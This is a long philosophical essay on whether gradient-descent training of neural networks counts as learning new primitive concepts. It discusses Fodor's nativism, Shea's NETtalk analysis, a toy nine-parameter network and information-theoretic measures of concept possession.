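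Stich agreed that random weights aren't representational atoms, but he complained that Clark never explained what he meant by "representation", so nobody could tell whether a trained network had gained any. Stich asked which parts of the network represent something, and what they represent. He also asked whether a network starts to represent a pattern at some moment in training or comes to represent it by degrees. A symbol in a language of thought doesn't represent its object by degrees, so if a network did, Clark would be using a different notion of representation. Stich also asked when, if ever, such a network misrepresents.

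These questions are hard to answer even for the nine-parameter network. A cut-off on h1 separates flurgs from other cards whenever the weights a1 and a2 are both positive. At the start a2 is −0.2, so no such cut-off exists. If training leads to the tidy solution, a2 must rise above zero at some step, and from then on such a cut-off exists. It is unclear whether the feature begins at that step, because if a2 were only 0.01, a triangle that isn't green would raise h1 by at most 0.0025 above its value for a card with neither property, which would hardly affect the rest of the network.

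Saying what h1 represents is no easier. Because the same two weights are positive, there is always a second, higher cut-off that only cards with both properties exceed, so h1 always carries information about "both" as well as "at least one". In the tidy solution, a second property raises h1 by about 0.00005. The output unit multiplies this by 20, which changes its total by about 0.001, too little to matter in practice. The case for saying that h1 represents "at least one" therefore depends on how the output unit uses it.

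Shea provides some of what Stich found missing, using NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into codes for its pronunciation. Its task was to identify speech sounds, but during training its hidden-layer activity also separated into a region for vowels and one for consonants. Shea applies two theories of content to this result. Fodor's own theory is roughly that a symbol means *vowel* if vowels cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because vowels do. On Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on which correlation explains why training led to correct outputs. On both theories, the trained hidden layer represents vowels and the untrained one represented nothing. Shea's theory also allows for error, since later layers would process a consonant that landed in the vowel region as a vowel. Neither theory is generally accepted, but Fodor's own theory supports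 his opponents in this case.

### Definable from the inputs, but not built from them

A nativist can accept that these representations are new and still deny that they are primitive. In the nine-parameter network, h1 seems to express GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and h2 seems to express GREEN AND TRIANGULAR, which would be complex concepts built from the inputs.

The reply is that we can define a unit's response in terms of the inputs even if the unit doesn't have representations of those inputs as parts. Suppose someone thinks that a card is green or triangular, and then finds out that it isn't green. They can conclude that it is triangular because GREEN occurs in both thoughts. But h1's activity is a single number, and no part of that number corresponds to green, to triangular or to "or". An engineer could add a unit that comes on when h1 is on and x1 is off, but it would need its own weights, which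 couldn't be worked out from h1's activity.

The nativist might look for the missing parts in the weights. In the tidy solution, h1 and h2 differ only in their biases, and this difference makes one unit compute "or" and the other "and". The biases are real structure, but the output unit receives only the activity they help produce. In a language of thought, by contrast, the parts of a complex concept are present whenever the concept is in use, so they can affect what a person infers from it.

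Shea makes the same distinction about NETtalk. The trained network responds to vowels by way of the letters in its input, but its representation of a vowel isn't defined as a complicated property of letter strings. The letter codes are part of what philosophers call a sustaining mechanism, the causal chain that keeps a representation connected to what it represents, so the vowel representation can depend on them without containing them.

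Definability from the inputs is also too broad a test of whether a feature is complex. Every hidden unit in a network like these is a function of the inputs, so every feature that training could produce would count as complex. By the same reasoning, the human concept RED would be complex, because a person's response to red things depends on the activity of cells in the retina. Fodor's 1981 argument requires most word-sized concepts to be primitive, so a nativist who relies on it can't use this test.

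But a representation can have a lot of structure even if none of its parts are concepts. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros is symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. In a symmetrical row, the contributions from the two halves cancel, so the unit's total input is zero. The weights in each half are in the ratio 1:2:4, ignoring sign and order, so no other row can produce zero. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with opposite signs. Any asymmetrical row therefore switches on one of the two hidden units, which turns the output off.

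One might define symmetry as "the first matches the last, the second matches the fifth, and the third matches the fourth", but no unit in this network responds to any of those matches. The network gets the right answer from a sum whose terms aren't concepts. The weights show that the output unit's feature has a good deal of structure, though someone who saw only that unit might think it had none.

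Rule and Piantadosi think DOG could have this kind of structure and still be primitive. So if the feature is a concept, the reply to the nativist supports the claim that it is primitive. The reply doesn't show that the feature is simple, and it would fail for any feature whose parts were available to the rest of the network.

In the family-tree network, Colin's pattern across the six hidden units is likely to be a complex representation, and is a better candidate for one than h1. The pattern has separate components for his tree, his generation and his branch of the family. Later layers can respond to one component and ignore the others, and the component for generation is much the same in his sister Charlotte's pattern. If the pattern is complex, training produced new combinations of features as well as new basic features, and not everything new in a hidden layer is primitive.

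### Deeper networks

In a network with more layers, the nativist has to say which parts of a complex representation were there before training. Hinton imagines a unit that turns on when the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age. The unit could then activate a feature for "old" in the part of the network that represents the answer. Such a unit may well combine OLD with SAME AGE. But the untrained network represented neither, so even if the unit is complex, the same question arises about the features in the layer below.

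The nativist can continue tracing features back to the inputs, but an image network's inputs are far cruder than green and triangular. A grayscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 brightness values. If a hidden unit comes to respond to dogs, its response is a function of those values, but the brightness of one pixel is hardly a concept from which anyone could assemble DOG. Which features large networks form is an empirical question, but a nativist can't show that those features are complex just by tracing them back to pixels.

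Sometimes even the individual inputs don't seem to represent anything. Shea describes a color-classifying network by Laakso and Cottrell (2000) that received twelve measurements of reflected light, each written as an eight-digit binary number, for a total of 96 inputs. Shea finds it very hard to see any single digit as a representation. This is a little too strong for the first digit, which shows whether the measurement is at least 128, but plausible for the last, which shows only whether it is odd.

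### Building primitives from parts that aren't concepts

Landy and Goldstone (2005), in *How we learn about things we don't already understand*, propose that people build primitives from material of this sort. They argue that a mind slowly develops special-purpose features and then constructs knowledge from them, so it does not need a permanent set of basic features. Their evidence comes from perceptual learning, the changes in what people can perceive as they learn to sort things into categories.

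Landy and Goldstone describe three ways people can acquire new primitive representations. People can become more sensitive to a physical stimulus. Guided by the features they already have, they can fuse elements of a stimulus into a single new feature or separate elements they previously didn't tell apart. They can also seek out new inputs, which then lead to new primitives automatically. A network in ordinary training can't seek out inputs, because engineers choose its examples. But backpropagation provides something like the guidance from existing features, since the error that reaches a hidden unit depends on the weights that already connect it to later units.

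Rule and Piantadosi, who are largely sympathetic, give the nativist's answer. The parts that aren't concepts must still be represented somehow, so the learner must have been able to represent the possible concepts before acquiring them. Representing the parts doesn't support the nativist's conclusion, because having the parts isn't the same as having the concept. The learner was able to represent the concepts beforehand only in the sense that the parts *could* be put together, which isn't enough for Fodor's circularity argument.

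In Rule and Piantadosi's own answer to Fodor, the learner still tests hypotheses. They argue that a mind could build a hypothesis from computations that aren't concepts and arrive at a new concept, just as a letter in a computer file is made of bits that aren't letters. This contradicts Fodor's claim that a learner can represent the content of a primitive concept only by using that concept. But they concede that it doesn't by itself answer the 2008 version of his argument, which also covers concepts with parts. Neither version would apply to gradient descent if it could produce a representation without confirming a hypothesis.

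## Training as a causal process that confirms no hypothesis

Fodor thought a mind could gain a concept either by reasoning from representations it already had or through a process that only neurology would explain. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks gradient descent fits neither description. He argues that training can turn units that represent nothing into a representation, and that this counts as learning even though the network never confirms a hypothesis. A nativist can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the network *learned* the representation.

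### Fodor's dilemma

Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, usually hold that a network's representations are distributed. Each representation is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Fodor asked what these representations are distributed over, and thought connectionists had only two possible answers.

They could answer that it is neurons, but Fodor thought this answer had no bearing on psychology. It would describe how brains physically realize representations. Every psychological theory needs some physical realization, and nobody thinks each concept has its own neuron.

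They could answer instead that it is other representations, which is how Fodor and his colleagues read Churchland. Connectionism would then be the old program of building concepts from concepts under a new name. Fodor considered that program a failure, partly for lack of definitions and partly because prototypes, the usual substitute, don't combine as concepts do. Laurence and Margolis (2002) explain one of his examples, PET FISH, in *Radical Concept Nativism*. A typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, but a typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is more like a trout.

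Shea replies that the units of a network need not be neurons or representations. Modelers don't claim that their units match neurons one for one, and in many networks a single unit represents nothing. The units still explain how the network develops.

Shea separates two kinds of explanation. To explain a trained network's behavior by what it represents, we have to identify the things that carry the content, which philosophers call vehicles. Explaining how a representation formed means identifying what the training process acts on. Fodor assumed that these were the same things, but Shea thinks a vehicle can be a pattern across many units even though we explain its development one unit at a time.

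The first update of the nine-parameter network has the second kind of explanation. The arithmetic completely explains the change in a1, without any assumption about what h1 represents. Shea's main example is a larger network.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe NETtalk in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. The network receives seven letters at a time and must output the sound of the middle one, with the other six as context. It needs this context because English spelling is irregular. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have".

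Each of the seven positions has 29 units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, so the network has 203 input units. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one output units stand for features of articulation, such as where in the mouth a sound forms and whether it is voiced, and the other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 adjustable numbers, and the weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3.

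Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks of this kind on the 1,000 most common English words. A version with no hidden units leveled off at 82 percent of sounds correct, and one with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent. They analyzed a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95 percent. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound of "k", they averaged the activity of every hidden unit. They then grouped the resulting 79 lists of 80 numbers by similarity. The main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowel lists grouped mainly by letter, while the consonant lists grouped more by sound.

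Neither the input nor the output has a unit for "vowel", but the researchers' output code comes close to supplying one. In their table, every vowel has a height (high, medium or low), and ordinary consonants have none. The correct answers therefore already distinguished vowels from consonants, so the network didn't discover the distinction unaided. Sejnowski and Rosenberg treated the codes they had chosen as a kind of "innate" knowledge, though none of it was specific to English. But the hidden units received only letters as input. The heights could affect them only through errors passed back from the output, so the vowel region in the hidden layer still needs an explanation.

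Shea writes that the hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training. This is plausible because the weights were random, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied their analysis to trained networks, so it doesn't test this. An untrained network might partly group the vowels, since English vowels often have consonants on either side and the input includes the neighboring letters. Shea's argument could still hold in that case, because he doesn't think a cluster is enough for representation.

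### When the vowel region has content

One property carries correlational information about another if its presence makes the other more or less likely. Wet pavement carries such information about rain without representing rain. The hidden units of an untrained network carry much information about their inputs. Shea claims that training turns some of this information into representation, and he thinks that both Fodor's theory of content and his own support the claim.

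Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence requires that anything else that activates the vowel region does so only because vowels do. The region also responds to a complicated assortment of letter strings. According to Shea, that response depends on the response to vowels, because grouping the vowels was a useful step toward the right output, and without it training would never have produced the response to the other strings. Before training, none of the hidden layer's correlations depended on another in this way, so the layer represented nothing.

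This is the weaker half of his case because it relies on the network's history, whereas Fodor's theory concerns present causal connections. The trained network detects vowels only through letters. If letter strings stopped activating the region, vowels would stop activating it too, so the vowel connection might seem to depend on the letter connection rather than the other way around.

Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, does take account of history, because it ties content to what explains the success of training. The output units represent speech sounds because the researchers graded their activity as speech sounds. The hidden region represents vowels because later processing uses the vowel-consonant distinction to reach the right sound. Before training, the network had no successful behavior to explain, so the region had no content.

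Sejnowski and Rosenberg's observations fit this account. Early in training, a network learning from a child's recorded speech produced one vowel for every vowel and one consonant for every consonant, so the vowel-consonant distinction affected its output before most others did. Well-trained networks rarely confused a vowel with a consonant. A direct test would be to move a letter's hidden activity from one region to the other and see how the pronunciation changed.

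They found that most hidden units took part in several regularities, but one responded only to vowels. That unit might represent vowels by itself, which complicates the claim that single units represent nothing. Shea's argument allows for such cases because he already treats the letter codes as causes of the vowel representation, not as parts of it.

### The assumption that Shea rejects

Fodor thought psychological explanations always appeal to the contents of mental representations, as when we say someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. According to Shea, he therefore assumed that if a psychological process produces a new representation, the contents of earlier representations must explain the transition to it.

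According to Shea, both of Fodor's arguments assume that new representations must come from old ones by transitions that make sense. On that assumption, whatever explains development must itself carry content, which is why Fodor considered only neurons and other representations. The assumption also leads to radical concept nativism, because such a transition could produce a primitive concept only if the learner could already represent its content.

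Shea (2011) made the same diagnosis in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, a commentary on Carey's book. He suggested that Carey avoids Fodor's paradox by rejecting the assumption. In her account of counting, children first learn the number words as a meaningless sequence. They later see a parallel between adding one object to a set and moving to the next word. Shea thinks nothing in the children's earlier representations makes this step a rational inference.

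What NETtalk learned can partly be explained by content. Its outputs and the researchers' correct answers both represent sounds, so we can say that the network got the "a" in "brave" wrong and training corrected it. This explains why the network came to pronounce "brave" properly. It doesn't explain the vowel region, because the errors concerned features such as height, voicing and stress, and none concerned whether a sound was a vowel.

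Shea counts the process as learning, even though reasoning plays no part in it, because it is a psychological process that extracts information from the environment. He illustrates this with Morton and Johnson's theory of face recognition. Thirty minutes after birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. Nobody thinks they learned this preference. It supplies a second system with input from faces, and that system gradually picks up the visual statistics that distinguish one person, say John, from everyone else. Evolution couldn't have provided information about John, so that information must have come from seeing him. If John had merely triggered a concept that was already in place, it would be an accident that the trigger had to be John.

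NETtalk passes this test easily. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that storing their 20,012-word dictionary would take nearly 2,000,000 bits, but the weights of the standard network held about 80,000, so a network of that size could not have memorized the dictionary. After training on only 1,000 words, the version with 120 hidden units gave the right sound for 77 percent of the letters in the whole dictionary. It had extracted regularities of English spelling from its examples.

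### What a nativist can do with the same facts

Shea agrees with Fodor that the development of many representations cannot be explained in terms of content, but he thinks Fodor was wrong to infer that they must be innate. By 2008, though, Fodor no longer drew that inference. He could describe NETtalk just as Shea does and add that nothing in its training served as evidence that the vowel region applies to vowels. By Fodor's definition of learning, the network acquired the representation without learning it.

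*Not rational, but not brutely causal either* (Antony, 2020) sets out Fodor's account of how people acquire concepts. Experience first leads a person to form a stereotype of, say, doorknobs, which is a statistical summary of what they tend to be like. Fodor allowed that people learn stereotypes. A neural process then "locks" a new concept onto the property of being a doorknob. This second step involves no inference or computation. Fodor wrote that it is "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does".

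Fodor also suggested that innate attractors in the brain might determine where the second step ends. An attractor is a state toward which a system's activity moves from nearby states, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. If people's brains have the same innate attractors, similar stereotypes could lead different people to the same concept. Shea objects that this account still treats far too much as innate.

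The same gradient descent updates make NETtalk sensitive to the statistics of letters and sounds and form its vowel region. A nativist could try to divide this training in the same way, treating the statistics as learned and the vowel region as a brute result, but gradient descent has no separate second stage that produces the region.

Margolis and Laurence point out that Fodor's first stage is a problem for him too. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, then by his own 2008 argument they must have each stereotype before they can learn it. If they learn stereotypes some other way, then learning doesn't require hypothesis testing, and perhaps they learn concepts that way too. The second possibility seems more damaging, because neural networks are good at picking up statistics from examples.

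Margolis and Laurence also doubt that a stereotype plus a brute process could produce the right concept. Many people have the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, yet they can acquire one concept without the other. Typical examples of basic colors are much the same across cultures, but the boundaries between colors vary, and children learn the boundaries of their own community. Networks are sensitive to such differences in teaching. If the nine-parameter network were trained on the same four kinds of card but with different correct answers, it would sort the cards differently.

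The doorknob/DOORKNOB problem is to explain why people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs if experience isn't evidence. Fodor answered that something is a doorknob partly because it leads minds like ours to acquire DOORKNOB. Shea replies that this can't be right for John, because John is a particular person whatever concept other people acquire when they see him. Vowels are a less clear case, but on Shea's account there is no puzzle about why NETtalk's vowel region came from examples containing vowels. The region formed because letters that stand for vowels behave alike in English spelling.

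### Learning without hypotheses

Margolis and Laurence argue that ordinary learning often involves no hypotheses. A person who learns a phone number doesn't guess the number and then look for confirmation. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN, and sees a black swan for the first time, simply forms BLACK SWAN. A mind could also have a mechanism that tracks two properties and forms a concept of their combination when they occur together often enough and seldom apart.

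Fodor demands that learning be rational. Margolis and Laurence answer that it may be rational enough if a mechanism reliably produces concepts that fit the environment, whether or not the learner could say what the evidence was. They decline to define learning, noting that Fodor himself thought hardly any word could be defined. Instead they describe three features of typical cases: the environment causes a cognitive change, the system that changes has the function of changing in that way, and the content of the person's experience is connected with the content of what they learn.

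Gradient descent has the first two marks, since engineers designed it to change networks in response to examples. It has the third only in part. NETtalk's examples contained vowels and the network came to represent vowels, so the contents are connected. But Margolis and Laurence also expect the process to depend on the contents of the states involved, and if Shea is right, the vowel region formed without depending on them. NETtalk would then be a less typical case of learning than their own examples. This doesn't exclude it, because they offer the marks as typical features, not requirements.

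Fodor has a subtler objection that applies well to networks. He noted that the ancient Greeks believed stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens, and that this false theory enabled them to think about stars. They learned the theory, but it doesn't follow that they learned the concept STAR, which they might have acquired merely as an effect of learning the theory. Similarly, one could say that NETtalk learned to pronounce English and acquired its vowel region as a by-product.

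Margolis and Laurence reply that a few flukes can't show that concepts are never learned. The vowel region also doesn't look like a fluke. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starts and found the same hierarchies in all three, apart from some details, although the weights were completely different.

A further question is how reliable the process must be. Cain accepts that children could in principle learn primitive concepts in the way Laurence and Margolis describe, by noting how things look and assuming that they share a hidden essence, but he doubts that children usually do. He argues that water's essence is its microscopic structure, whereas milk's has to do with its origin and function, and that a child's experience of the two liquids rarely shows which kind of essence matters. Different children might therefore end up with different concepts. This is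 an objection to the idea that learning explains why communities share their concepts, but it leaves room for a single child, or a single network, to learn a concept that others don't share.

Antony defends a position between Fodor's and his critics'. She describes two toddlers who bump their heads on a bunk bed and then have the concept BUMP for the first time. The first toddler gets the concept from perceiving the bump. In the second, the bump happens to jiggle the brain in a way that produces the same concept. The event and the concept are the same in both cases, but only the first toddler's concept is based on the experience. Antony agrees with Fodor that neither toddler reasoned to the concept. For her, a process is rational only if the physical properties that drive it mirror the steps of a good inference. She concludes that there must be a third kind of process, neither rational nor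 brute, which she calls "intelligible-causal". Gradient descent seems a natural candidate, unless its updates mirror inferences, as some Bayesian readings of training imply.

### Four routes to the same weights

Suppose four networks with the nine-parameter architecture end up with exactly the weights of the tidy solution. The first gets them by gradient descent.

The second gets them by random search. A program makes a small random change to the weights, runs the network on the cards, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. For example, at the arbitrary starting weights, raising c3 by 0.1 would lower the loss on the green circle from 0.616 to 0.571, so the program would keep the change if it tested only that card. Lowering c3 by 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.663, so the program would undo it.

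The third network's weights are copied from the first network. The fourth network's weights come from a random number generator that happens to produce the same nine values. At 8 bits per parameter, the chance of drawing those exact values is 1 in 2^72.

All four networks now respond identically to every card. If only some of them learned, the difference must lie in how they got there.

| Route | Would different correct answers have led to different weights? | Did this network's own errors guide the result? |
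|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Random search that keeps improvements | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Yes, through the first network | No |
| Lucky draw | No | No |

By Shea's standard, gradient descent and random search both count as learning, because both extract information from the examples. In random search, the examples only determine which changes are kept, whereas in gradient descent they also determine what each change is. Because random search produces a complete candidate before testing it, it is closer to what Fodor had in mind, although its candidates do not come from the evidence.

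Copying is harder to classify. The third network never dealt with a card, and if it is a separate learner, its case resembles the neurosurgery that Fodor contrasted with learning. Copying also differs from teaching, because a student who hears a definition of VALID ARGUMENT has to understand the words, as Margolis and Laurence note, while the copied network does nothing with what it receives. But engineers routinely put the same trained weights on many machines and speak of one model. If the copy is the same model as the original, it has already learned whatever the original learned.

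Random search raises the same question about what counts as the learner. A program could make each change in a new copy of the network and delete whichever version did worse. The sequence of surviving weights would be the same, but the process would look more like natural selection, and Shea doesn't count what an infant inherits through evolution as learned.

The lucky draw isn't learning on anyone's account. Margolis and Laurence say the same of a dancer who guesses the right sequence of steps before she has seen the dance. On infotel semantics, the lucky network may not even have acquired a representation, because no history of training explains what it does. On Fodor's theory of content, it should represent whatever the first network represents, because its causal connections are the same.

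Suppose now that an experimenter tests the lucky network on the cards and keeps it because it gets them all right. This is random search that succeeded on the first try. Margolis and Laurence argue that confirmation can be part of learning a concept even if it comes after the concept first appears. With this test added, the whole process might therefore count as learning, even though the network was produced by luck, because the experimenter used the cards to help decide whether to keep it.

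This suggests that the line between learning and other causal change depends partly on whether features of the examples explain the learner's weights. That isn't sufficient, since sunlight explains why skin tans and nobody thinks the skin has learned anything. The examples also have to explain why the learner ends up representing one thing rather than another. Antony's second toddler fails this second condition, because the jiggle would have produced BUMP whatever the experience had been of. NETtalk meets it if its vowel region represents anything.

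Fodor could reserve the word "learning" for processes in which evidence confirms a content. All four routes would then be mere acquisition, unless the candidates in random search count as hypotheses. But he would still need a way to tell the routes apart. Sejnowski and Rosenberg point out that they could have trained NETtalk on any language with the same letters and sounds, and it would have learned to pronounce that language. Weights drawn at random would be no more likely to suit the training language than any other.

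## The view that having a concept is a matter of degree

The three views so far treat having a concept as all or nothing. Rule and Piantadosi think this is a mistake. They propose that a mind can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and they measure the degree in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

They start from the fact that the same situation can lead a person to many different thoughts. Something has to determine which concept the person uses, and picking one out of many takes information. Part of it may already be built into the way the person's mind selects concepts, and the rest has to come from elsewhere. They define:

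degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c. R(c) is the part of that information the learner still has to extract from the environment to represent c. "Environment" here covers any source outside the mechanism that selects concepts, including the learner's own memory. While someone is using a concept, R(c) is zero and they possess the concept fully.

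### Four word processors

Rule and Piantadosi explain the formula with imaginary word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters. English is partly predictable, so each character carries only about 1.2 bits, and the whole text takes about 587,000 bits to specify.

The first program has only a keyboard, so nearly all of that information has to come from the typist. The second also has a button that produces the entire book. The third has 19 unlabeled buttons, each of which adds one chapter to the end of the document. The buttons can be pressed once each in 19! (about 1.2 × 10^17) orders, so picking the right order takes log2(19!), or about 57 bits. The fourth has an unlabeled button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences.

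For the fourth program, they give R, the amount the user has to supply, as 36,316 bits and conclude that the program possesses 94 percent of the text. But they calculated R with a natural logarithm, whereas the 57 comes from a logarithm to base 2. In bits, R is about 52,393, so the program possesses 91 percent. The error doesn't affect their argument.

| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share possessed |
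|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0% |
| A button for each sentence | about 52,393 | 91% |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the book | almost none | almost 100% |

All four programs have a keyboard, so they can all produce the same texts. If possessing a text meant being able to produce it, all four would possess *The Hobbit* equally. But the keyboard-only program's code doesn't contain the text, whereas the one-button program's code must, because pressing a button can't supply 587,000 bits of information.

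R(c) can also be larger than T(c). Someone used to thinking of space and time as Newton did may need more information to acquire RELATIVITY than it takes to specify the concept. Rule and Piantadosi call such a concept "anti-possessed". On this view, concept learning is common, because any learning that lowers R(c) counts as partly acquiring c.

### What training adds to a network

Rule and Piantadosi don't apply their measure to trained networks, but the nine-parameter network is small enough for the measure to be calculated exactly. Let c be the rule the network has to learn, "green or triangular but not both". This is one of 16 possible rules, so T(c) is 4 bits if all 16 count equally.

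To estimate R(c), suppose someone has to send the right answers for the four kinds of card to a person who has a copy of the network. By a standard result in information theory, an answer to which the network gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to send, which is the network's ordinary loss in different units. At the arbitrary starting weights, every output is close to one half, and the four answers take 4.01 bits. The untrained network therefore possesses the rule to degree −0.01, which is practically not at all. In the tidy solution, the answers take less than 0.001 bits, so the network possesses the rule to almost the full 4 bits.

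Nobody can list the possible rules for a large network, but one can ask how much information it takes to specify the network itself. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that it takes very little before training, because the architecture and a random seed are enough. The seed is a short number from which a program generates all the starting weights. A billion weights at 16 bits each fill 16 billion bits of storage, but a short program and the seed will reproduce the untrained network exactly. Reproducing the trained network also requires the training data, which is the source of the extra information in its weights.

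Measuring this extra information is harder, because the size of the stored weights greatly overstates it. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that a million weights at 32 bits each come to 32 million bits. That is about 200 times what it takes to send the labels for the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, without a model. They got far better results from prequential, or online, coding.

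In this method, Alice has the photographs and their labels, and Bob has only the photographs. They agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.

1. Alice sends the first few labels in a code that treats the ten classes as equally likely, at 3.32 bits per label.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on those labels. They use the same seed, so they end up with identical weights.
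3. Alice sends the next block of labels in a code based on the network's predictions. Labels that the network predicts well cost little.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Bob ends up with the trained network without Alice sending any weights. The total number of bits sent fell from 166,000 to 45,300 for CIFAR-10, and from 199,000 to 4,100 for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Anyone who has the images and the agreed setup can therefore rebuild the trained digit network from about 500 bytes.

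Some of those bits only encode labels that even the final network would predict poorly. Blier and Ollivier therefore subtract the number of bits needed to send the same labels to someone who already has the final network. They interpret the remainder as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the training loss curve and the level at which the loss finally settles.

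### How good the estimate is

The remainder includes the extra bits that result from learning slowly. In the nine-parameter network, encoding the "yes" for a green circle takes 0.89 bits at the starting weights. After one update on that card, encoding the "no" for a green triangle takes 1.71 bits, more than the 1 bit it would take by guessing. Large networks can have the same problem on a larger scale. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks needed 5,000 examples before its running total fell below the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model.

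For language models, the estimate can exceed the size of the stored weights. Finzi and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. At a billion parameters, the curve they fitted gives roughly 19 billion bits, while storing the weights at 4 bits each takes 4 billion. But the estimate grows only with about the square root of the number of parameters, so they expect it to become a tighter limit than the stored size somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

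It also isn't obvious in principle that any part of the total belongs to the network, because every bit Alice sends encodes a label, not a weight, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise treats the subtraction as a convenient but crude estimate. Yang and colleagues partly justify the subtraction by proving that, if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the number of bits needed to specify the final weights. That number assumes the recipient already knows how likely the training procedure is to produce each possible set of weights.

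Memorization causes a more serious problem for anyone interested in concepts. Suppose the digits in MNIST had random labels. Almost certainly no code could compress them, so Alice would have to send about 199,000 bits. A large enough network could still memorize the labels, and Alice would then need to send almost no bits to someone who had that network. The difference would be nearly 199,000 bits, far more than for the real digits, although the network would have learned nothing about digits.

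Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by instead subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels of an equal number of new examples with the final network. When the labels are random, the network does no better than chance on new examples, so the result is about zero. This version is better here because having a concept should help with cases the learner hasn't seen.

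### Which language to count in

T(c) depends on the language used to specify the concept. The figure of 587,000 bits for *The Hobbit* assumes a code that exploits the regularities of English. With a plain code of 8 bits per character, the total would be 3,912,000 bits, and the same sentence-button program would possess 99 percent of the text rather than 91. A nativist could even choose a language that has CARBURETOR as a basic symbol, which would make T(CARBURETOR) tiny.

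Rule and Piantadosi reply that if T(c) is the length of the shortest program that produces c, its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant. This constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and it is the same for every concept. They conclude that T(c) is still relatively objective. Their argument works for very complex concepts, but for a simple one the constant could be larger than T(c).

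The question of what training adds has a better answer, because the gain in possession doesn't depend on the language chosen for T(c). Possession is T(c) − R(c), and training lowers R(c) but leaves T(c) unchanged, so the gain is the drop in R(c). The nine-parameter network gained about 4 bits whichever language we choose. R(c) still depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, as it should, because it describes a particular learner.

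### Bits and concepts

Donoway and colleagues state that the information they measure is predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information". This matters because the one-button word processor possesses nearly all of *The Hobbit* but has no concepts at all. Rule and Piantadosi say that strings of text aren't concepts. They argue only that concepts, like strings, are computational objects, so selecting one must take information whatever theory of content is right.

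That is reasonable, but it means we need such a theory before we can use the formula. R(c) is the information a learner needs to represent c, so we have to specify what counts as representing c. The calculation for the nine-parameter network avoided this by counting correct answers. By that count, the tidy solution and its sign-flipped version have the same R for the rule, although h1 responds to opposite things in the two.

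The number of bits is also a poor guide to the number of concepts. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that structure in rare inputs contributes little to their measure. A network that came to represent aardvarks would gain very few bits by doing so if aardvarks rarely appeared in the data. A large gain in bits shows that the data changed what the network can predict, but we have to look inside the network to find out whether a new concept produced the change.

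### Does the measure change the subject?

A nativist could say that R(c) measures how easily a mind can access a concept, whereas Fodor was asking whether the mind has it at all. The formula has a consequence that supports this objection. Suppose a person has 1,024 concepts and is equally likely to use any of them. Selecting DOG takes 10 bits. If the person learns another 1,024 and uses them just as often, selecting DOG takes 11 bits, so by the formula they possess DOG less than before. Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can raise R(c) as well as lower it, but it would be more natural to say that the person still has DOG as fully as ever and has more alternatives to it.

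They answer the general complaint with a comparison. If you pick 4 avocados and now have 10, you must have had 6 before. Someone who counts potential possession as possession would say you always had 10, because you always could have had them. Counting bits gives the two sides something to measure.

Donoway and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, draws out a latent ability or teaches the model a new one. The model's performance beforehand may not settle this, because a latent ability can look just like a missing one. But drawing out a latent ability may take only a few examples, which is less information than teaching a new one requires. A nativist who says that training merely makes a concept manifest could therefore be making a testable claim, provided that possessing a concept means that very few bits of information are enough to draw it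 out, and not just that the model could acquire it.

The measure has more trouble with Fodor's 2008 argument that nobody can test a hypothesis without already having every concept in it. Rule and Piantadosi promise a fuller response in their closing discussion but never mention the argument there. Their most relevant claim there is that belief fixation is itself a form of concept acquisition. If the subject in the flurg experiment starts with 16 equally likely rules, it takes 4 bits to pick out "green or triangular". Learning that a green circle is a flurg and a yellow square isn't leaves four rules, so it then takes only 2 bits. By this measure, the evidence has increased the degree to which the subject possesses the concept.

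Fodor would say that the subject could think of things as green or triangular all along, and that this is all he meant by having the concept. The reply fails if having a concept is defined that way. It offers a different definition, under which Fodor's contrast between learning a concept and changing one's opinion is no longer sharp.

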